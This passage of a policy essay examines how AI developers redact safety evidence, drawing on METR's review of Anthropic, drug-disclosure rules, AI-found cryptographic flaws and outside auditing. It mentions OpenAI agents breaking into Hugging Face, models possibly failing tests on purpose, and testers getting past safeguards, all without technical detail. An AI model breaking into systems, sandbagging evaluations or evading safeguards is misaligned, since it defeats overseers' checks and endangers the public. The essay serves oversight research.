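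METR explains that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The METR team did not agree unanimously on the doubling. Readers therefore lose more from the redactions than they would if the evidence were a simple count that any competent reviewer would interpret the same way. They get one team's interpretation and a warning that others are possible, whereas when York and Oregon analysed the same Medtronic data, readers could see two interpretations and the reasons for each.

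METR's review had limits besides redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers know about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

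### What a reader can build on a redacted finding

The day after METR published its assessment, a colleague who had not worked on it tried to work out its implications. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the premise that if AI has doubled the overall pace, researchers must be much more than twice as productive.

Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

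Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic model and assumes the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour if computing power is fixed. Labour must then become 4 to 9 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had estimated in an informal Slack poll that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

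The match is striking but weak evidence. Staff voted in the poll with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose. An error in the square-root assumption would also change the answer considerably. More important, Cotra assumes that AI is responsible for most of the doubling, and she acknowledges that METR's reasons for thinking so "have been redacted". She works at METR, but she had not seen the unredacted version. Other readers can use her calculation to see what would follow if METR is right, but they can't use it to check METR's view.

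Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a better reason than most companies give for commercial secrecy, because faster progress everywhere would endanger the public as well as hurt Anthropic. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

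Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, accepted the redactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as a condition of getting any report. He wanted fewer of them, and particularly regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. He also thought that the US Congress should subpoena the full text. Based on the public version, he thought METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to print. METR's wording does suggest this, but readers cannot check it.

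### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion publication shows most clearly what confidential access makes possible. METR had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public about the speed of its research with what Anthropic wrote for internal readers.

In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate what one of the company's leading indicators implied for the pace of research, and got 1.97.

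The public sentence accurately describes Anthropic's best estimate, because 1.97 is less than 2. It would also be accurate if the best estimate were 1.3, which would be a very different situation. Suppose the true figure follows a bell curve around the estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value invented for this example.

| Best estimate | Is it below 2? | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
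|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Yes | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.6% |
| 1.97 | Yes | 44% |

Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it would have put that chance below 44%, but still high enough to call the possibility plausible. Someone who read only the public version could not tell whether Anthropic was well below 2 or close to it.

Readers did take the sentence as reassurance. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors in August that the company "does not yet believe" that AI has doubled the pace of its research. That fairly paraphrases the public report, but the private report was much less definite.

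The number 2 matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI, as a warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic had privately written something close to this, so on this point METR disagreed mainly with the public wording and much less with what the company believed.

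Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have given readers more information than "less than two". This change would have done Anthropic very little harm, since a competitor couldn't learn from "roughly two" how to speed up its research. A competitor might learn how far ahead Anthropic was, but the published phrase already gave a ceiling.

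Anthropic's defence is reasonable. It thought the estimate was too high, and a company that rounded up whenever an estimate came near the threshold would raise too many false alarms. But it could have published the estimate along with its doubts. The European Ombudsman found a similar mismatch between published text and withheld numbers in one of the Humira reports. In both cases, somebody could find the problem only by comparing the two versions.

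The correction also came late. METR published its comparison on 5 November, nearly three months after the risk report. In the same week, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted, and within days the company told investors that it had done so.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, a critic of these arrangements, has argued that METR cannot really check Anthropic. Much of the evidence relevant to that claim comes from METR's own disclosures.

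Money is probably the smaller problem. Donations fund METR, and it doesn't accept payment for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so it could survive without any particular AI company. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it free model access and tokens (the units companies use to measure model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. During the November assessment, METR mostly used Anthropic's free tokens to analyse data.

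Staff can also move between the two organisations. One member of the November team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the same conflict. This is a sensible precaution for one case, but frontier developers want to hire the researchers who can assess them, so similar conflicts will keep arising.

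METR depends on the companies most for access, since it can't write this kind of report without it and a company can choose not to invite METR back. A reader who commented on the four-company report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

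METR's record gives some reason to doubt that this has made it compliant. In May, METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR wrote that a published risk report understated the pace of acceleration, and it disclosed that Anthropic had cancelled a check. Mowshowitz adds that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have just confirmed what it already believed.

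The record gives less evidence on the most important question, which is whether METR would reject Anthropic's overall conclusion if it were wrong. Whenever METR has given an overall verdict on one of Anthropic's risk arguments, it has criticised details and agreed that the risk was low. A tough reviewer would do the same if the risk really was low, but so would a reviewer that felt free to criticise everything except the final conclusion. Readers could more easily tell which kind of reviewer METR was if another team, with different funders and no hope of being invited back, had reviewed the same confidential files, as the two Medtronic teams did.

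Anthropic's criteria say that a full reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and be approved by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but a reviewer who meets them still depends on future access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Chan and Huamani. In a later announcement about independent evaluators, Anthropic described more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had received. The companies' support makes it easier for METR to get access, but an endorsement from the company under review is not much evidence of independence.

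### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. This became a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications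 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives outsiders confidential access needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and someone can break those rules while doing legitimate safety work. Outsiders don't know what information the three shared or what they had permission to share, so they can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

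The effect on outside review depends only partly on who was right. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied on about fifteen staff interviews, and some of the most useful evidence came from frank remarks, such as a researcher crediting hiring for much of the speed-up. Employees who aren't sure what they may discuss will probably say less. A reviewer might then receive every document it asked for and still miss doubts that people had not written down.

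### Should reviewers publish evidence or verdicts?

If outsiders can't be sure how independent a reviewer is, they have good reason to want to see its evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written six weeks before the November assessment appeared, develops this point into a general argument about what outside reviewers are for. Cotra thinks people have been too quick to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so reviewers have no agreed standard to apply.

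She would rather have reviewers behave like scientists, who think of possible dangers, look for evidence for and against each one, and publish as much of that evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust a reviewer not to lie about what it saw, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra gives several reasons. Legal and social barriers make it hard for companies to share detailed information with competitors in private, so their researchers learn about each other's safety work largely from public documents. Scientists outside the companies could also contribute, and they might weigh safety against speed differently because they would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain than company employees from faster progress. Published evidence would also let people judge the reviewers and make it harder for a company to hire a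 friendly one.

Cotra gives the example of METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader would interpret the report about as well as she does.

The argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. Cotra hopes that if one company publishes a good way to train or monitor its models, others will copy it and everyone will be safer. The argument is weaker for evidence about how fast research is going. Estimates of algorithmic progress would let outside scientists check METR's doubling, but they might also help a competitor work out which methods are worth pursuing. Cotra accepts that complete openness isn't possible and that reviewers will have to work around redactions of intellectual property.

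But that objection doesn't justify every redaction that a company says protects against acceleration. It is a good reason to redact a technique or a measurement that reveals one, but a much weaker reason to redact a rough total, a statement of uncertainty or a sentence like the one Anthropic wrote privately in August. Readers could have read "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" without learning anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

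## Which drug-disclosure rules carry over to AI safety arguments, and which fail?

Under European drug rules, Anthropic would have struggled to keep its private estimate of research speed out of the public version of its August report. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) would have asked how publishing the exact words could hurt the company. EMA can insist on an answer because drug companies must submit their evidence, in a set format, to an agency with the power to publish it. Hardly any AI developer has to submit evidence on those terms.

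Two of the main drug rules, giving a reason for each redaction and listing facts that can never be secret, would carry over with modest changes. A standard format would work for individual tests but not yet for whole safety arguments. Letting an outside body decide on redactions and publishing rejected applications both require a regulator with powers that few governments have taken. The rule of publishing by default is wrong for evidence that is itself dangerous.

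| Drug rule | What it relies on | What AI has now |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by default | A public agency holds the file, and little in it is dangerous | Compulsory summaries in California and the EU |
| A reason for each redaction | Agency staff read the reason and can reject it | Published reasons in California, which nobody routinely checks |
| Somebody else decides | A company cannot sell the drug without dealing with the regulator | The developer decides |
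| Facts that can never be secret | Agreement on what readers need in order to judge a trial | No general list |
| Standard report format | Settled trial methods | A different format at each company |
| Publication of rejected applications | An official application and an official refusal | No public approval process for most models |

### A reason for each redaction

EMA makes drug companies justify each commercial redaction in a table. AI developers could do the same without much work, since METR found only five redactions in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

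The test for redactions would have to change, because EMA's covers only harm to the company from publication. AI developers also redact to protect the public, so they should state who could get hurt, how, and for how long. Navaie's proposed form covers most of this for hazardous material. A developer that claims a commercial loss should have to explain, as drug companies do, how a competitor would use the passage.

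EMA keeps the completed tables private. This is tolerable for drugs because agency staff have read the passage and can refuse the company's request. AI has no such staff, so giving reasons privately would not restrain anyone, and the reasons have to be public.

Sometimes publishing the reason for a redaction would reveal what was redacted. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions in the November assessment "challenging to describe clearly" without revealing what the company wanted to hide. A developer could write a vague reason for readers and store a precise one with the unredacted text. California already requires developers to keep that text for five years. If the state's attorney general later investigated, a precise reason written at the time of publication would be much better evidence than one the company's lawyers wrote afterwards.

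### Facts that no developer could hide

EMA will not withhold a trial's outcomes, protocol, statistical methods or side effects, whatever the company argues. A fixed list like this establishes what must be published before any company has a bad result to protect. It is also easier to enforce than case-by-case decisions, because any reader can see whether an item is missing. For both reasons, AI probably needs this rule more than any other drug-disclosure rule.

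EMA can put a whole protocol on its list because a drug protocol contains nothing dangerous. An AI developer's test plan may contain 150 harmful requests, so an AI list has to name kinds of fact instead of documents. For tests of safeguards, it could include:

- how many testers took part, their experience and the hours they worked
- the rule for deciding that an answer was harmful
- the result with its margin of error, and the best score any tester achieved
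- the version of the model and safeguards that the company tested
- every test the company planned, including any it dropped
- the company's own estimate, wherever it compares one with a threshold
- any systems or groups of users that the argument leaves out

Estimates and exclusions belong there because Anthropic left its estimate of nearly 2 out of the public August report and the contractor platforms out of the February one. (A list would have caught the second omission only if Anthropic had remembered that the platforms existed.)

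METR has been proposing parts of such a list since January 2025. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it accepted that companies need not share everything about their models, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asked them to publish policies on how they decide to scale up, how they will disclose dangerous capabilities, and how they will reduce the risks from developing models and using them internally. It also wanted much stronger whistleblower protections, to give the public some assurance that companies were following those policies.

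California has since required large developers to publish a framework of roughly this kind. But a policy describes what a company intends to do, and readers also need to know how well its tests worked. METR staff later contributed to two standards that deal with evidence more directly, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). STREAM covers what a company should share to show that its evaluations were rigorous, and at that time it focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

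METR also admitted in the four-company report that it had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. A July 2026 post on METR's site sets out which questions outsiders should try to answer after an AI agent misbehaves, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

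### Tests that nobody has agreed on

Drug companies and regulators agreed on their report format in 1995, nearly half a century after the first modern randomised trials. By then, doctors could get a fair idea of a trial's design from the phrase "randomised and double-blind". AI safety has no such shorthand. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but Cotra points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

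A standard format might therefore come too early. Companies might fill in every box for tests that later turn out to be worthless, and regulators might treat a complete form as proof of safety.

That worry applies much more to a format for the whole argument than to one for reporting a single test. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede, so a fixed outline would mostly preserve early guesses. But a developer can report who took part in a test, what they did and how it scored the results before anyone has settled which test is best. Readers need these details more when methods are unsettled, because they can't rely on a method's reputation.

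### Products that keep changing

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for as long as the company sells it, but developers may retrain or replace an AI model within weeks. A safety argument can therefore describe a model that few people still use. METR published its verdict on the research risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 113 days after that date. Redacting safety arguments on EMA's timetable, which could run to 84 days, would create much the same problem.

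This is a good argument against copying EMA's timetable, but it does not justify keeping the evidence private. A developer could publish immediately with every redaction it wants, mark each one, and restore any passage whose redaction fails a later check. EMA already does something similar when a company challenges its redaction decisions in court.

Old evidence can also remain useful if readers know how far it applies. When drug companies change their manufacturing processes, they have to show regulators that the product is still equivalent. AI developers could say which version they tested and what has changed since, but the changes may be trade secrets, as they were with Opus 4.1. A developer that won't describe a change could instead repeat the test on the new version and publish the score.

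### No public approval, so no refusal to publish

EMA can overrule a company about redactions partly because anyone who wants to sell a medicine in the EU has to apply for approval. People who looked to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for lessons about AI have mostly concentrated on this control over market access. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would review some algorithms before they reached the market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) valued the FDA's model largely because it makes companies produce information, since drug companies have to run expensive trials before they can sell a drug.

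In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that a simple version of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. Their doubts are about approval, but a government could require developers to submit and publish evidence without deciding which models are safe.

The United States may already have a form of AI model approval that the public can't see. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", but doesn't name the models and says it is unclear why officials keep the practice quiet.

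If the report is right, American officials are refusing models without publishing the kind of information that is now published when a drug is refused. Refusals matter to outsiders because a danger in one model may also exist in similar models from other developers. The companies are unlikely to publish this information themselves, judging by drug makers, whose press releases left out most of the statements in the FDA's rejection letters. Officials could publish the developer's name, the date and a broad category of concern without explaining how to reproduce the dangerous behaviour.

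Outsiders would also need a list of the models that exist, like the list of antidepressant trials that Erick Turner's team compiled from FDA files. METR's *AI action plan comment*, from March 2025, suggested that the US government prepare to require outside oversight of developers' plans for public safety and national security, as well as reports of training runs and deployments above some scale. METR did not propose a public register of these reports, but even a list of names and dates would show which large models never got a system card, including those a developer used only internally.

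Until a regulator has power over redactions, outside reviewers can do part of what EMA does. In November, METR could tell readers which of Anthropic's redactions were material, but it could not restore any of the redacted text.

### Secrecy instead of patents

A drug company can publish a trial report and keep its market because patents and data exclusivity delay copies. AI developers have little comparable protection. To patent a training method, a company must publish it, and a competitor could then use it privately for years without anyone noticing. Disclosure may therefore do more commercial harm to an AI developer than to a drug company.

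This is a strong argument for secrecy about how companies build their models. It is a much weaker argument for hiding test results, because nobody can use a result like "the typical tester got 4 out of 150" to build a better model. Free-riding is also less of a problem than with drugs, because one developer's test results are very little evidence of whether another developer's model is safe.

AI secrets probably also lose their value sooner than drug secrets. If companies replace their models every few months, a two-year-old detail about filtering training data may be of little use to anyone. Disclosing it on a fixed date would then do the developer very little harm. Evidence about the pace of research is probably the main exception, since old figures could still help competitors work out which methods had worked.

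### When the finding itself is dangerous

The EMA can publish trial results by default because they rarely endanger anyone once the patients are anonymous. Some AI evidence can be dangerous to publish, and the clearest recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online data private.

AI developers do publish attacks on cryptography when the risk is low. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any production system.

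The weaknesses made public in December affect cryptography that people rely on now. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

| Question | What the two companies disclosed |
|---|---|
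| Do weaknesses exist? | Yes, in the underlying mathematics of some current cryptography |
| What is unaffected? | The US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics |
| What should people do? | Switch to those standards, as both companies plan to by mid-2027 |
| How serious is it? | No immediate threat to the public |
| Which algorithms are affected? | Not named |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
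| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with exact timelines withheld |

Most of these choices are easy to defend. People who run computer systems need to know what to switch to, and they can switch without seeing the attack. But outsiders struggled to judge how worried to be. On 2 December the NSA wrote of "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

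*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's full wording, which partly explains the difference. The agency was describing the discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers, and a threat can be significant without being immediate. VandeHei adds that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, which neither official statement made clear. Including this would have told the public much more about the danger, though it might also have encouraged others to try.

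Leaving the algorithms unnamed may have kept less secret than it seems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had received a briefing and could not give all the details. He told readers to assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of cryptography. He may only have meant that the new standards replace both. Still, people need to know what to replace, so useful advice tends to narrow down what is being withheld.

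The missing dates are harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside can check this. An exact date might show a foreign government which generation of models can do this work, but the companies could have avoided that risk by publishing only the number of days between discovering each weakness and reporting it to officials.

The usual way to handle a weakness that people can repair would be to delay publication, but here the delay would have to be long. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so the attacks could expose old messages even after everyone has switched encryption. The safe publication date depends on how long those messages stay sensitive, which could be decades for some government or medical records.

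Secrecy may not last that long anyway. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to improve. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of attacks on systems in use but objects to slowing the research. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her distinction is still useful, because a rule can limit what companies publish without limiting what they study.

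The US government went further and asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging what the public should know, since an agency that breaks codes has reasons to keep a weakness secret. It doesn't seem to have kept this one secret, because it issued its warning sooner than the companies expected.

Outsiders can sometimes check a dangerous finding easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written about the July attacks, explains that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company could also keep the code private and prove its claim by recovering a key that an outsider had chosen. For a subtler result, such as a faster but still impractical attack, a computer-checked proof helps, but experts must also confirm that the theorem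 means what the company says it does.

Recovering one cryptographic key proves that an attack works, but an AI developer usually wants to show that its model can't do something or that its safeguards will hold. No single success proves that, so readers need to know what testers tried and how hard they tried.

### One claim, item by item

Consider again the invented company's claim that its safeguards would hold off most novices, which it tested with twenty people and 150 harmful requests. All the figures below are invented too. The number of requests each tester got answered was:

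0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 13

The average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.9. With twenty testers, the margin of error is 2.09 × 2.9 ÷ √20, or about 1.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 5.4. The company has to decide what to do with each part of this evidence.

| Item | Decision | What readers get | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test design | Publish | Hours, pay, tools, and the version of the model and safeguards | Of almost no use to an attacker |
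| Sample size | Publish | 20 testers, their backgrounds, and 150 requests | Same reason |
| Result and margin of error | Publish | All twenty scores and the interval | Readers need them to redo the calculation |
| Graders | Summarise | Three specialists, their marking rule, and their 94% rate of agreement | Their names are private, and the answer key is dangerous |
| Prompts | Withhold | The number of requests in each broad category | Close to a list of what an attacker would need |
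| Failure cases | Delay the methods, withhold the answers | 80 answers obtained by three methods, two of them now repaired | A repair makes a method safer to describe, but a harmful answer stays harmful |

Publishing all twenty scores lets readers check the margin of error. A tester who finds one way past the safeguards can often use it again, so treating the test as 3,000 separate attempts (20 × 150) gives an interval that is too narrow, 3.1 to 4.9.

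Readers can also see from the scores that one tester got 13 answers, which they couldn't tell from the average. In the company's original calculation, the AI model added 2 expected deaths a year, below the ceiling of 5. If the added risk rose in proportion to the number of answers, and every novice did as well as the best tester, the model would add 2 × 13 ÷ 4, or 6.5, expected deaths a year, and the claim would fail. Proportional risk is a crude assumption, and most novices presumably wouldn't do that well, but a reader with only the average couldn't do this calculation.

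The company could write "redacted for public safety" in place of the missing material. A more useful note would read:

> We removed the 150 requests, the answer key and the 80 answers that testers obtained. We did this for public safety, because the material could help someone plan a biological attack. We do not expect that to change, so we have set no release date. The removal materially affects our conclusion, because our argument assumes that the requests cover every step at which a novice would need help, and readers cannot check this from the public version. Two biosecurity specialists from outside the company have read the removed material. One thought the requests covered every such step. The other thought they covered one step too thinly, and we will add 12 requests to the next test. We also removed descriptions of three methods for getting past our filters. We have repaired two,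 and will publish each description 90 days after its repair if the repair holds. We will next review these redactions on 1 June 2027.

An attacker would gain very little from the note. Publishing it would embarrass the company somewhat, because the company has to admit that a specialist had doubts and that one method still works. A company would be tempted to leave out both facts, so both should be on the list of things it can't hide.

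With this version, readers can recalculate the result, try other assumptions about the attackers and ask about the unrepaired method. They still have to rely on two specialists, whom the company chose, to judge whether the 150 requests were the right ones.

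## Which access arrangements could let more researchers check the claims?

The invented company chose the two specialists who judged its 150 harmful requests. Other arrangements could include more people or let someone else choose them. So far, the arrangements that give outsiders the most information have admitted only a few people.

### A portal for safety evidence

AI developers could copy the drug portals, with an independent panel to approve projects and a locked workspace for the analysis. None seems to offer such a portal yet. For the invented company's test, it might work like this:

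1. The company lists every test it ran, including any it left out of its report.
2. A researcher proposes a project, such as checking whether the typical tester's score would still be 4 if partly harmful answers counted.
3. A panel that the company doesn't control checks the researcher's purpose, skills and conflicts of interest. The company can object on security grounds but can't reject the project for lacking merit.
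4. The researcher signs a contract and analyses the scores, logs and marking decisions in the workspace.
5. The portal's staff check the results for dangerous details before releasing them.
6. The researcher publishes the findings, and the portal posts a summary even if no journal wants the paper.

The first and third steps are there because drug companies decide which trials to list and can refuse many requests.

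A locked workspace would protect AI evidence less well than it protects patient records. It stops researchers from copying files but not from remembering what they read. Remembering a stranger's blood pressure harms nobody, but a researcher who reads a correct answer about making a biological weapon could remember the important part.

The most dangerous text would therefore have to stay hidden even inside the workspace. A researcher could write a program that searches the testers' transcripts and returns only counts, such as how many of the 80 harmful answers concerned the same step. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. Somebody would then have to check the AI's work, preferably on a sample that a cleared specialist has also read.

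Researchers might also not use the access. They rarely use the drug portals to check a company's original result, and they probably wouldn't use an AI portal to check a developer's claims unless somebody paid for the checks.

### Deeper access to the models

Researchers can also leave the company's records alone and collect new evidence from the model. An ordinary customer sees only the model's final answers, after the company's filters have acted. A developer can give a researcher several kinds of extra access:

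- the model's raw chain of thought
- a version without safeguards, which shows how much harm the safeguards are preventing
- models that the company has not released
- permission to train the model further, or to examine its internal workings

Outside evaluators already get some of this access, as METR did in its four-company exercise. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, have also tested model versions without the usual restrictions.

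Further training can help show whether a model failed its tests on purpose, which the outside reviewers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could not settle. If a small amount of extra training makes the score jump, the model probably had the ability already and wasn't showing it. A small change would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability, because the training might not have been enough to bring it out.

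Researchers with access to an unprotected model could also repeat the invented company's whole test using their own requests, which would help check whether the original 150 were well chosen. Twenty testers working 80 hours each at $50 an hour would cost $80,000. A second drug trial usually costs far more, so AI researchers have a better chance than drug researchers of checking a claim by repeating the experiment.

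The developer usually decides who gets this access and on what terms. Researchers without an agreement can probe the public model, but trying to get past its filters may break the developer's terms of use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends safe harbours, which legally protect outside evaluators who test a model in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want to limit this protection to people who follow established good practice, so that attackers can't claim it.

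Researchers with access to a model can test what it does, but they cannot learn from those tests whether staff read the alarms from the company's monitoring.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor usually works in the developer's offices, with about as much access as an employee who does similar risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They recommend that embedded assessors start by examining how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

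The company and the assessors would first agree on access, security and legal protection. The assessors could then use internal systems, interview staff and read documents. They could ask for anything else they needed, and the company would have to explain any refusal. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months.

The company could remove sensitive information from the report but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would tell readers whether any redaction was material. The company would then publish a list of the recommendations it intended to follow. If a serious problem remained, the assessors could take it to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to the government.

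To check claims on site, researchers need the right permissions and enough people. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Anthropic has since gone further. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, among others. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-member METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

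*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, partly because METR has too few staff. Gyges also objects that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself disclosed, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

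Gyges's third objection is the most serious. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas bank supervisors, to whom Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators, get their power from the law. More staff and stricter conflict rules would answer the first two objections, but only a law or a binding contract would answer the third. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, since they want government to have a role as embedded assessments mature.

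Embedding also does little to let more people check a claim. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed the value of repeatable tests alongside access. Researchers elsewhere cannot repeat a finding that depended on Anthropic's internal tools unless the METR team publishes enough detail for them to build similar tools.

### Professional audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of AI auditors, who would verify developers' safety claims much as accountants verify financial statements. An auditor would examine confidential material, let the company correct factual errors, and write a report in a standard format. The public might get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. The auditor would state the assumptions behind the report's conclusions, which would lapse once an important assumption stopped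 being true.

Each audit would have one of four "AI Assurance Levels", showing how much the auditor relied on the company's own statements. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter.

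For the invented company, a level 1 auditor might accept the twenty scores and check the reasoning built on them. A level 2 auditor might also read the session logs and interview the testers. At level 4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had run a second test, got a worse result and hidden it.

The emphasis on the whole company is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the most visible system and misses a riskier one. Anthropic's contractor platforms are an example. An auditor could have tested the filters on the public version of Claude, correctly found that they worked, and never learned that contractors were using Claude without them.

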